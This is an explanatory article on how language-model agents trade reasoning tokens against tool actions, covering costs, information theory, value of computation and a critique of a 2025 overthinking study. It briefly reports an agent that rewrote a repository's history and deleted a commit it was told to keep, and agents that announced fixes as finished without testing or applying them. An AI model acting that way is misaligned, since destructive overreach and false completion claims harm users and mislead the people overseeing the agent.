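# Thinking versus acting in language-model agents: how reasoning tokens trade against interaction with the environment

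## How an agent spends its budget on thought and on action

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running a command, opening a file or searching the web. After each action, the model receives the result and generates the next action. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a "harness", the code that builds the prompts, runs the tools and feeds the results back. Other researchers call this code the scaffold.

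An agent can use its computing budget to reason or to act. When it reasons, it generates text for itself to work through a plan or check an idea before acting. This text is made up of reasoning tokens (a token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word). When it acts, it does something in its environment and reads the result. Two 2025 studies examined this choice. One found that software agents that relied on internal reasoning instead of feedback solved fewer problems, and the other found that web agents gained more from extra actions than from longer thought before each one. Comparing the two options requires some care about how much computation each uses, which depends on how an agent runs.

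### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a small date library. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the programmer's request. This text is the context, which is all the input the model has when it generates its next output. The model first generates some reasoning tokens, perhaps stating that it needs the error message before it changes the code. It then generates an action, which here is a command that runs the test. The scaffold runs the command and appends the output to the context. The output shows that the test expected 29 days for February 2000 but the function returned 28. This output is an observation, and an action and its observation together make one step.

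The model then processes the whole context again, which now includes its own earlier text and the error message. It opens the source file, and this second observation shows a rule that treats every year divisible by 100 as an ordinary year, omitting the exception for years divisible by 400. In the third step the model edits the rule, and in the fourth it reruns the tests, which pass. It then writes a message to the programmer instead of taking another action, which ends the loop. The full record of reasoning, actions and observations is called the trajectory.

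Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's request to the final message, but many research papers use it for a single step of the cycle, so turn counts are not always comparable.

The alternation of thought, action and observation goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes an agent as a policy π(a|c), which gives the probability of each action a in a context c. Ordinarily the actions come from a set A that the environment accepts, such as "search" or "open". ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An action from L is a thought. It doesn't affect the environment, so it produces no observation and only adds to the context for later thoughts and actions. On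 question-answering tasks, Yao and colleagues made the model think before every action. On a text game and a shopping site, where a task could take many actions, they let it think only at some points, which the model selected.

ReAct's results were mixed from the start. With Google's PaLM-540B and a simple Wikipedia lookup tool, it scored 60.9% on the fact-checking benchmark Fever, against 56.3% for reasoning alone and 58.9% for acting alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, it scored 27.4%, below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success on the text game to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, and found that neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained it. This is a serious objection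 to the 2022 evidence, but it has less force against the loop as a way to build agents, since current models reason and call tools without such examples, and Claude Code and Codex both use the same pattern.

### Three ways to spend more

An agent's operator can use more computation at run time by allowing longer reasoning per step, more steps, or more parallel samples. In the date library, the agent might use longer reasoning to work through the full leap-year rule before the edit, and more steps to search for other functions that use the rule and run their tests too. With parallel sampling, the operator might start five separate attempts on five copies of the library and keep one of the patches, a procedure known as best-of-n.

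Best-of-n needs a way to choose among samples, such as a test suite for code or a majority vote for questions with short answers. In 2022, Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains of reasoning per question, with no actions, and took the most frequent answer, which raised HotpotQA accuracy from 29.4% to 33.4%. When they combined voting with ReAct's lookups, 3 to 5 samples were enough to match the result of voting alone with 21. A few observations could therefore replace much of the sampling, at least on questions that Wikipedia answers.

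The operator or the scaffold sets an upper limit on the number of steps, called the horizon. Yao and colleagues set it at 7 steps on HotpotQA and 5 on Fever because more steps did not help. Three years later, in *MiroThinker*, the MiroMind Team (2025) trained a research agent for up to 600 tool calls per task and named "interactive scaling" as a dimension of improvement alongside model size and context length. An agent may stop well before the horizon, which does not determine whether it stops at a sensible moment.

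The usual control on reasoning is an effort setting. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists levels from "none" to "max", though no single model supports all of them and the newest ones don't accept "none". The setting affects actions as well as the amount of reasoning per step. Anthropic's *Effort* guide calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and explains that lower levels also lead to fewer tool calls, with several operations combined into one. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) likewise found that higher effort lengthened both the computation within each call and the trajectory as a whole. An experiment that varies only the effort setting therefore changes thought and action together, and cannot by itself show which of them made the difference.

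Thought and action can also substitute for each other, so cutting reasoning can increase the number of steps an agent takes. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran two open-weight models in Claude Code with and without reasoning. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Google's Gemma 4 averaged 18 steps with reasoning and 109 without. Most of the extra steps came from repeated attempts to edit files, 95% of which failed. The other model, Qwen3.6, showed a much smaller gap, so the size of the effect reflects Gemma's behavior on these tasks more than that of agents in general.

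### What a step costs

The model retains nothing between calls except what the scaffold sends it, so every step has to process the history again. Let the first prompt have P tokens and let each step add k tokens of reasoning, action and observation. The first step processes P tokens, the second P + k, and step number i processes P + (i − 1)k. The sum over n steps is

nP + k·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With P = 2,000 and k = 1,000, ten steps process 65,000 tokens and twenty steps process 230,000. Doubling the steps multiplies the input by about 3.5, because the second term grows with the square of n.

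Input tokens grow only in proportion to the number of separate attempts. Two ten-step attempts process 130,000, twice as many as one such attempt and well below the 230,000 for a single twenty-step attempt. A longer thought before one action adds its length to the output once. If the thought stays in the history, every later step processes it again as input, so reasoning early in a trajectory uses more tokens than the same reasoning near the end.

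Providers reduce the quadratic term with prompt caching. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored computation. Bolin writes that with cache hits, the computation for a whole conversation grows linearly rather than quadratically. The bill does not become linear, because providers still charge for cached tokens, though at a lower rate. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price list, a million tokens cost $10 as fresh input, $12.50 when written to the cache, $1 when read from it and $50 as output. The table applies these prices to the input of the example above, assuming that the earlier history is in the cache at every step.

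| Steps | Input tokens processed | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.65 | $0.19 |
| 20 | 230,000 | $2.30 | $0.47 |
| 40 | 860,000 | $8.60 | $1.33 |

Caching reduces the quadratic term without removing it, and the size of the reduction depends on the provider and the model. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists cache reads at a tenth of the normal input price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1.

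The same prices give a rough exchange rate between thinking and acting. Yuan and colleagues measured average contexts of 69,000 to 80,000 tokens on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. For an agent with 75,000 tokens of history, just reading that history for one more step costs 7.5 cents from the cache, as much as 1,500 reasoning tokens. Without the cache it costs 75 cents, as much as 15,000 reasoning tokens. At the start of a trajectory, with 2,000 tokens to read, a step costs very little by comparison. Because the price of a step depends on the length of the history and whether it is cached, a comparison at equal numbers of tokens can come out differently from one at equal cost.

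Across the workloads that Yuan and colleagues traced, the models took in 54 to 560 times as many tokens as they generated, yet they spent 91% to 98.6% of their running time generating text. Reading took little time because between 84.6% and 99.5% of the input came from the cache. It stays fast only while the input remains cached. When the researchers ran more agents at once than their processors' memory could support, the share of input from the cache fell from about 98% to between 16% and 26%, and each agent's output slowed by up to two thirds.

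Systems also differ in what they keep in context. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 by default discard the reasoning from earlier exchanges with the user, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it. Both keep reasoning within a single request, which is what matters for an agent working alone on a long task. *MiroThinker* keeps every thought and action but only the most recent tool results. In the example above, a context of 256,000 tokens, the size *MiroThinker* uses, would be full after 254 steps, so an agent could not get near 600 without pruning of this kind. Codex replaces a history that has grown too long with a shorter version, which Bolin calls compaction. Pruning and compaction both reduce cache reuse, since a cache hit requires an identical beginning and the model must reprocess everything after a change.

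### Costs that tokens leave out

Token counts leave out some of the time and money that acting takes. Yuan and colleagues found that tools took between 2% and 29% of an agent's running time, with the highest share on general-assistant tasks that involved fetching web pages. Some tools also carry a fee per call. OpenAI (in its *Flagship models* price list) and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, on top of the charge for the tokens in the results. Anthropic also charges $0.08 per hour of running time for agents that it hosts. The search fees are small, but they add up when an agent makes hundreds of calls.

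Side effects are harder to account for. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to clean up a code repository and, at maximum effort, rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit it was supposed to preserve. The same model passed at lower effort. Damage in a benchmark disappears with the sandbox, but damage to a company's real repository might be permanent, and no later step can unsend an email or reverse every payment. Bad reasoning may mislead later steps, but it doesn't change anything outside the agent. This is a reason to think before deleting a database but not before rerunning a harmless test. Side effects also limit parallel sampling, since an operator can copy a folder of code five times but cannot try five versions of the same purchase and keep the best.

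### Learning from whole attempts

An agent's habits of thinking and acting come largely from training. Yao and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate 3,000 trajectories that had ended in correct answers. Models trained this way learn nothing from failed trajectories, whereas reinforcement learning uses both successes and failures. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible next outputs. A rollout is a trajectory that the policy generates for training or evaluation, and the reward is a number that scores it, for example 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they do not.

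In a common arrangement, the training program generates several rollouts of the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. Say eight agents attempt the date library and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. The program then adjusts the model's weights to increase

advantage × Σ log π(aₜ | cₜ)

for each rollout, where the sum runs over everything the model generated, thoughts as well as actions, but not over the observations, which the environment produced. Outputs from successful rollouts become more probable and outputs from failed ones less so. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, a real danger on long tasks and with a horizon that cuts attempts short.

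The method's main weakness is that it uses a single reward for the whole trajectory. A successful agent may have opened three irrelevant files before it found the faulty rule, and the update reinforces those detours as much as the correct edit. A failed agent may have found the fault but made a typing error in the repair, and the update then discourages the good search along with the bad edit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Such errors tend to average out over many rollouts, but longer trajectories need more rollouts because more decisions share each reward. The problem is especially awkward for reasoning. If an agent generates 500 tokens of thought before the correct edit, the reward does not show whether it would have made the same edit without them.

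## What reasoning can supply and what an observation can supply

Whether those 500 tokens of thought could have improved the edit depends on what information the model already had. A model generates a thought from its context and its weights. If neither contains the deciding fact, more thought can only produce a guess, and the agent has to get the fact from the environment. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) put this informally in *Thinking vs. Doing*, writing that longer thinking "simply reorganizes information that the agent already has". In their example, an agent booking a hotel can reason at length about one listing and still miss a better one that it never opened.

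### The information argument

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes the point exact. Let Z be a fact about the environment that the agent has not seen, such as the time-zone setting of a server. Let C be the context, W the weights and T the thought that the model generates from them. Sampling adds some randomness to T, but that randomness has no connection with the server. Then

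I(Z; T) ≤ I(Z; C, W)

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information of X and Y, the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, a thought contains no more information about the server than the context and the weights did before it. A longer thought doesn't change the bound, and neither does a second call in which the same model criticizes its first answer. An observation escapes the bound because it depends on Z directly. A command that prints the time zone gives one result on a server set to London time and another on a server set to Tokyo time.

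Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, apply the inequality to coding agents and call the resulting limit the "internal ceiling". They offer it as an explanation for their finding that extra reasoning stopped helping on hard coding tasks while repeated testing and revision continued to help.

Reasoning can draw on the model's weights as well as its context, so the model may know a fact that the agent hasn't seen in this task. A model can often recall the source code of a popular library without opening it, but not a private repository or an edit that a colleague made yesterday. The context can also lose information. *MiroThinker* drops old tool results to save space, so an agent of that kind may have to reread a file.

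In parallel sampling, an agent that writes five patches and takes a majority vote still draws only on C and W. If it instead runs the test suite on all five and keeps one that passes, the test results are observations, but they only select one patch out of five, which conveys at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. Li and Shi point out that even a perfect selector cannot return a program that the model never writes. An agent that reads the error message before writing the next patch can use much more of the information from the same test.

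### What the inequality leaves out

Suppose that the context contains the number 8,051 and the agent's task is to find its prime factors. The number determines its factors, so by Claude Shannon's standard measure, the context already holds all the information and thinking adds none. The agent still has to work out the answer, for example by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The data processing inequality describes what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could extract from the context, but a language model's computing power is limited. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, acknowledges that processing can make a computation tractable even though it cannot create information.

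Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for reasoners with limits. Let V be the set of prediction methods that a reasoner is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average error (measured as log loss) that any method in V achieves when it predicts Y without help, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it achieves with X as input. The usable information in X about Y is then

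I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. With a smaller V, processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has almost no usable information about its subject for a reader who understands the language but cannot break the cipher. Decrypting the message makes much more information usable to that reader, although it adds none in Shannon's sense. Reasoning can likewise increase the information usable to an agent by turning a long log into a short statement of what went wrong.

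Computation alone can produce substantial knowledge and skill. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cite mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms without outside data, and AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from only the rules of its games. AlphaZero did this over a long training run, so it is weak evidence about what an agent can get from a few thousand tokens before one action. Finzi and colleagues also discuss strong pseudorandom generators, which compute their output from a short seed. Without the seed, no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish that output from chance. An answer can therefore be implied by the context and still require more computation than the agent has available.

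This weakens the information argument for coding tasks in particular. Li and Shi take the target to be the correct program, as the task determines it. If the prompt does determine the program, the context already contains full information about it, and the ceiling is a perfect score. One of their examples is code that compares software version numbers, which they test on the ordering of pre-release versions. The ordering rule is public, so a model that has learned it could find a mistake by tracing its own code. A failing test mostly saves computation, because it spares the model that tracing and shows which of many cases needs attention. Li and Shi caution that the inequality bounds information and does not directly bound quality, and they treat their experiments as the evidence.

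### Where thought and action overlap

An action can also return something that the context already implied. When an agent runs a script to multiply two long numbers, the scaffold appends the product as an observation, but the product depends only on the script. Under the information argument, this counts as reasoning, although the agent has reason to prefer the script because it takes less compute and is more accurate than multiplying in words. If the script instead queries a database that the agent has not read, the result depends on information outside the context.

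People make use of the same overlap. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied players of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling pieces together. Although each piece was already in full view, players rotated it on the screen partly to see how it would fit, since this was quicker, easier and more reliable than imagining the rotation. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions, in contrast to pragmatic actions, which bring the task closer to completion.

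Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, apply the distinction to language-model agents. They describe a Rubik's Cube behind an interface that shows one face at a time, where reasoning about the visible face will not reveal the colors on the others. An agent can acquire missing evidence, transform evidence it already has, or probe a system to produce evidence that did not exist before, such as by building a circuit to test whether a material conducts electricity. Liu and colleagues hold that longer reasoning helps in none of these cases. This seems right for missing facts and untried experiments but too strong for evidence in an awkward form, because a model can sort a table or restate a log in its own reasoning. Whether it should use a tool instead depends on the resources each option requires.

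So the division between reasoning tokens and steps is only a rough guide to what an agent can learn from each. Under the information argument, a result adds information only if it depends on something that the context and weights don't determine.

### The value of looking and the value of thinking

An agent also needs to know whether a piece of information is worth its price. Decision theory has had an answer since the 1960s. Let U(a) be the utility of action a, a number for how good its outcome is. Without further information, the best the agent can expect is the highest average utility among its actions. After an observation o it can update its probabilities and choose again. The net value of the observation is

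E_o[max_a E(U(a) | o)] − max_a E(U(a)) − cost

The first term averages over the possible results because the agent must decide whether to look before it knows what it will find. Without the cost term, the expression is the value of information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to agents that can question a user. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and it stops asking and acts when no question has a positive net value.

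An observation has value only if at least one of its possible results would change what the agent does, so a fact can be new, true and relevant and still have no value. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this principle, using a solver to compute how much each missing fact could change the best plan.

The counterpart for thought is the value of computation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson applied information value theory to computations and I. J. Good independently proposed something similar for chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do, in work including *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). The formula stays the same, except that the result of a computation replaces the observation. *Computing the Value of Computation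 for Planning* (2018) describes that result as an "internal piece of information".

The result of a computation follows from what the agent already has, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it. The theory gets around this by treating the results of unfinished computations as uncertain. Before an agent factors 8,051, it can assign probabilities to the possible answers and estimate how much knowing the right one would improve its actions. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to language-model reasoning.

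### A worked example

Suppose a program built on the date library sends a report one day late. After reading the main files, the agent assigns probability 0.6 to a wrong time-zone conversion and 0.4 to a badly formatted date from another program. Each cause needs a different patch, and the agent has one attempt. A working patch scores 1, a failed one scores 0, and every 1,000 tokens used subtracts 0.02. If the agent patches the more likely cause immediately, it succeeds 60% of the time.

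The agent could first run a 500-token test that points to the true cause 90% of the time, whichever cause that is. The test points to the time zone with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the agent's probability for that cause then rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. It points to the date format with probability 0.42, and the agent's probability for that cause then rises to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. Either way, the agent should act on the result, and overall it succeeds with probability 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90.

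Instead, the agent could spend 2,000 tokens thinking through the files already in its context. Half the time it finds a decisive clue, such as a log line that rules out one of the causes, and the patch then works. Otherwise, the patch still has a 0.6 chance of working. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80.

| Before patching, the agent | Chance of success | Gain | Cost | Net value |
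|---|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| runs the test | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| thinks at length | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| runs the test, with a delay that costs 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| thinks at length, with no clue in the files | 0.60 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The test is the better choice at first, but a heavy penalty for delay makes it the worse one. If the files contain no clue, patching immediately works better for the agent than thinking.

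The agent could also think first and run the test only when it finds no clue. This plan succeeds 95% of the time with an average penalty of 0.045, which nets 0.305, slightly more than the test alone. With the delay, it nets 0.205, because the agent waits for the test only half the time. Comparing single steps misses such plans, so the full definition of the value of computation in *Learning to select computations* (2017) counts the benefits and penalties of the best sequence that could follow.

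Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. Perfect information would raise the agent's success rate from 0.60 to 1, a gain of 0.40. At a cost of 0.00002 per token, the bound is 20,000 tokens. An agent that expects to use more than that on this decision is reasoning too much, although a single run may exceed the bound.

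The other result concerns the one-step rule, under which the agent continues only if the next computation alone is worth running. Whenever the agent would continue under this rule, it would also continue under the best policy, but the rule often makes it stop too early. Suppose the test were only 60% accurate. One result in favor of the date format would make the two causes equally likely, so the agent would have no reason to switch patches and a single test would be worth nothing. Two independent results in favor of the date format would justify a switch. Running two tests raises the chance of success to 0.648, a net gain of 0.028 after subtracting 0.01 for each test.

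Real agents don't start with these numbers. Dong and colleagues have the model estimate the probabilities, predict how a user would answer each question, and estimate how those answers would change the probabilities. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two 2025 models, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, give the agent probabilities and costs directly. Making the estimates also takes computation, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so any practical rule has to be approximate.

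### When to look and when to think

Acting has the advantage when the facts the agent needs are missing from its context. If q is the chance that the thought finds a decisive clue (one half in the example), the net value of thinking is 0.4q − 0.04. Thinking beats the quick test only if q is above 0.825 and the delayed test only if q is above 0.325, and its net value is negative if q is below 0.10. But q may be unknown, because files that the agent has read only in part and files that never contained the clue can look much the same in its context.

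When the context states the problem completely, the agent has no hidden facts to discover and should usually think, though it can still run code where a program would be more efficient. Examples include the factoring task, a proof, and a scheduling puzzle with all its constraints in the prompt. A request to fix a bug in a large repository usually leaves out facts the agent needs, even when the request is clear.

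Acting also requires feedback that distinguishes between the possibilities. The 60% test carries about 0.03 bits of information in Shannon's sense, but a single run of it is still worthless. Li and Shi describe a similar requirement, the coverage principle, under which feedback helps only as far as the instrument can observe the fault. In their coding experiments, a linter, which checks source code without running it, didn't help with bugs that appeared only at run time. On slides, a model that reviewed screenshots made the layouts worse because the screenshots had cropped out the faults. Liu and colleagues also point out that a value-of-information rule can rank only the actions that the scaffold provides.

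The effect of reversibility depends on which action the agent can undo. If replacing a failed patch carries a penalty of only 0.05, trying the patch is a good way to find out whether it works. Patching at once and correcting any mistake yields 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98. Running the test first would then add only 0.005 after subtracting the test's own penalty, and the long thought would lower the yield by 0.03.

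Suppose instead that a wrong patch corrupts customer records and causes an extra loss of 1. Patching at once is then worth only 0.2. The test nets 0.59 and the thought 0.36, each about twice as much as before, so the test is still better. A dangerous final action is therefore a reason to find out more, by whichever means is better. Danger favors thought over observation only when the observation is dangerous too, for example when the agent can run the test only on the live database. Hay and colleagues note that the computation needed to simulate an action usually doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is, so the agent can think through a dangerous test with no more computation than a safe one.

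But thinking has drawbacks beyond the tokens it uses. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) weighs the expected gain from a new plan against the tokens, the delay and "instability", the wasted motion of an agent that keeps changing its plan. The paper also argues that a new plan becomes more valuable as the old one goes out of date, especially after a surprising observation. In the bug example, a test result that fits neither cause would be a good reason to stop and think, because the agent would have new evidence that it couldn't yet explain.

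## Overthinking in software engineering agents

Real agents choose between running a test and reasoning further, but they don't first calculate the value of the test, and early reasoning models often chose badly. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) made the first large study of this choice in software engineering. They call it the reasoning-action dilemma. Acting takes time and fills the context, but reasoning relies on the model's existing picture of the environment, and if that picture is wrong, one error leads to the next.

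Cuadron and colleagues define overthinking as relying excessively on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use essential feedback. By this definition, the number of reasoning tokens doesn't determine whether an agent is overthinking. An agent can reason for 10,000 tokens without overthinking if it then runs the right test. An agent may be overthinking even if it reasons for only one sentence before declaring an untested patch finished.

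### The models and the benchmark

The study dates from February 2025 and covers models from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025. Some are reasoning models, which are trained to generate a long chain of thought before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. Others lack that training, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. All are now old. Depending on its configuration, o1 solved between 21.0% and 47.7% of its tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) reports that the best agents of February 2026 solved just under 80% on the same benchmark.

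The benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories. The agent receives a GitHub issue describing the problem and the repository as it was before the human fix, and the benchmark runs the project's tests on the agent's patch. The research organization Epoch AI cautions that the benchmark mostly tests simple bugs in well-known code, which models may have seen in training. Failing to inspect the code may therefore hurt an agent's performance less here than it would in a private repository.

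Every model ran in the same scaffold, the CodeAct agent from the open-source platform OpenHands. The scaffold provides tools to edit files and run shell commands, and a "finish" call that ends the attempt.

### Three patterns

Cuadron and colleagues identified three patterns of overthinking in the trajectories. In one, analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and makes little progress. One agent that had to add a "skip-checks" option to a command wrote a twenty-step plan, expressed confidence in its "comprehensive approach" and ended the task.

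Rogue actions are several dependent actions that the agent sends at once, without waiting for the result of each. An agent working on Sphinx, a documentation tool, sent a file edit together with two shell commands to confirm the change and run a script that reproduced the bug. The commands made sense only if the edit had worked. In terms of the information argument, the agent chose both commands without the observation that should have informed them.

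In premature disengagement, the agent predicts success or failure and stops without checking. One agent got an error message about a missing file, apologized for being unable to solve the problem without outside help, and stopped.

The patterns overlap, since the agent with the twenty-step plan also stopped too early. "Overthinking" is also a loose name for them, because the agent that gave up after one error showed hardly any thought. OpenAI doesn't reveal o1's reasoning tokens, so nobody outside the company could check how much the model thought before acting. Cuadron and colleagues therefore concentrated on visible behavior. Their study can show that o1 acted without enough feedback, but not that long reasoning was the cause.

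### How the overthinking score works

To measure these patterns at scale, Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each trajectory and score it from 0 to 10. They set the temperature to 0 to make the scores as repeatable as possible, and they didn't tell Claude whether the patch had worked. Claude was instructed to assess whether the agent preferred its internal reasoning to interacting with the environment. They meant to keep the word "overthinking" out of the instructions, in case Claude interpreted it differently than they did, but the required answer format still includes a field named "overthinking_score".

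A score of 0 to 3 means the agent always interacts with the environment, 4 to 7 means it sometimes relies too much on its own reasoning, and 8 to 10 means it relies on its reasoning completely. A run scores 8 to 10 if the agent ends the task without checking or sends several actions without waiting, although a run can include one instance of the latter and still score 4 to 7.

Cuadron and colleagues also gave the judge worked examples, including one in which an agent that applies the same failed fix three times in a row gets 0, with the comment that being stuck in a loop is good. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), a study of debugging trajectories, instead lists repeated identical actions among the habits that waste effort. The score therefore depends on whether an agent waits for feedback but depends little on whether it learns from that feedback, even though the definition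 of overthinking covers both.

Another example gives a score of 10 to an agent that announces a fix but finishes without applying it. That run would fail the benchmark's tests regardless of the agent's reasoning. Withholding the test outcome from the judge doesn't help, because the judge can already see the failure in the agent's behavior. Part of the relation between high scores and failure therefore results from how the scores are defined.

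To check the judge, four experts scored 20 randomly chosen trajectories by hand. The published comparison plots average scores for four models and reports a rank correlation of 0.8. With only four models, this means the two rankings differed by one swap of adjacent models, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. The experts were also much harsher, with averages between roughly 3 and 9, compared with 0 to 4 for the judge. This is weak support for a score the study applied to thousands of trajectories.

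### Scores and solve rates across models

Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.505, compared with 2.228 for the other models. Cuadron and colleagues describe the reasoning models' score as "nearly three times higher", but it is about 1.6 times the other models' score.

In both groups, models with higher scores solved fewer issues. Cuadron and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group, relating the score to the percentage of issues solved.

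| Group | Slope | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | −7.894 | 0.892 | below 0.001 |
| Other models | −15.938 | 0.839 | 0.010 |

Each additional point on the overthinking score was associated with a solve rate about 8 percentage points lower for reasoning models and about 16 lower for the others. R², the share of the variation in solve rates that the line accounts for, was very high in both cases.

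However, the fits rest on only nine points for reasoning models, three of which are versions of o1, and six for other models. Each point averages one model's results, so the lines compare strong models with weak ones. A more capable model probably uses its tools better and writes better patches, which would produce the same lines even if overthinking did no harm. The results on model size fit this explanation. Cuadron and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with a reasoning family derived from them, at 32, 14 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the smaller models had higher overthinking scores in both families. They suggest that small models struggle to understand the environment and fall back on their own reasoning, but they call for further work to confirm this.

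They also suspect that the slope is steeper because models without reasoning training handle chains of reasoning badly. A simpler explanation is that these models' scores vary less. A slope equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the solve rates divided by that of the scores. The two correlations are almost equal, at −0.94 and −0.92, but the scores have a standard deviation of 0.75 for the non-reasoning models and 1.77 for the reasoning models. Since the spread of solve rates is similar in both groups, the narrower spread of scores makes the slope about twice as steep, without any difference in how the models handle reasoning.

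The counts in *The Danger of Overthinking* are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 4,018 trajectories and the results section gives 3,908. The text mentions 19 models, but the appendix lists 17. Fifteen configurations attempting all 500 tasks would have produced 7,500 trajectories, so many configurations must have attempted only part of the benchmark. The paper still has only one public version, dated 12 February 2025, so these discrepancies remain uncorrected.

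### Reasoning models that did not overthink more

Training a model to reason does not always make it neglect its environment. DeepSeek-R1 had about the same overthinking score as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was trained from. Cuadron and colleagues attribute this to R1's size and its limited reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, but this is a guess, since they did not test a version of R1 with more such training. QwQ, with 32 billion parameters, scored 2.28, and the non-reasoning Qwen2.5 of the same size scored 2.31. The difference between the reasoning and non-reasoning averages must therefore come from other models.

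More reasoning didn't raise the score within a single model either. With o1, the average was 2.774 at low effort and 2.426 at high effort. Cuadron and colleagues call the low-effort score "35% higher", but by these averages it is 14% higher. They also call the difference statistically significant, which is doubtful. Scores vary widely from run to run, with standard deviations of about 3. With independent samples, a difference this small would need around 560 runs at each setting to reach the usual significance threshold, and the benchmark has fewer tasks than that. A test that paired runs of the same task might need fewer runs.

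Still, nothing in the o1 comparison suggests that a larger reasoning budget makes an agent interact less, and *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) found that recent models take more actions at higher effort settings. The 2025 study's data are more consistent with the view that an agent with too little room to reason gives up or batches commands more readily, so it would be a mistake to cite the study as proof that coding agents should think less.

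### Keeping the run with the lower score

The study proposes a form of best-of-n in which an operator runs o1 several times per task at low effort and keeps the trajectory with the lowest overthinking score, instead of paying for high effort. With one run per task, o1 solved 29.1% of the tasks for $1,400 at high effort and 21.0% for $400 at low effort. The table compares the proposed method with the share of tasks that at least one run solved, which is the most any selection method can achieve.

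| Low-effort runs per task | At least one run succeeds | Lowest-scoring run succeeds | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 21.2% | $400 |
| 2 | 32.0% | 27.3% | $800 |
| 3 | 38.0% | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| 4 | 39.0% | 29.3% | $1,600 |

With two runs, the operator gets close to the high-effort result for 43% less money. With three, the result is slightly better than the high-effort one and 14% cheaper. A fourth run makes the result worse, possibly because each extra candidate adds another chance that a wrong patch will get a low score.

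The improvement of "almost 30%" and the 43% saving in the abstract have different baselines. The improvement is relative to a single low-effort run, which costs half as much as two, and the saving is relative to high effort, which solved slightly more. No single comparison in the study shows both. The costs, including the $800, also cover only the o1 runs and leave out the judge, which has to read every trajectory in full.

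The sample was probably small as well. Every solve rate on 500 tasks would be a multiple of 0.2%, and 27.3% isn't. The selection results match 21, 27, 30 and 29 successes out of 99, so the experiment seems to have used about 100 tasks. With that many tasks, the 90% confidence interval around 27.3% runs from about 21% to 35%. We can't tell from these data whether two or three selected runs are better or worse than one high-effort run, and the decline at the fourth run is a difference of one task.

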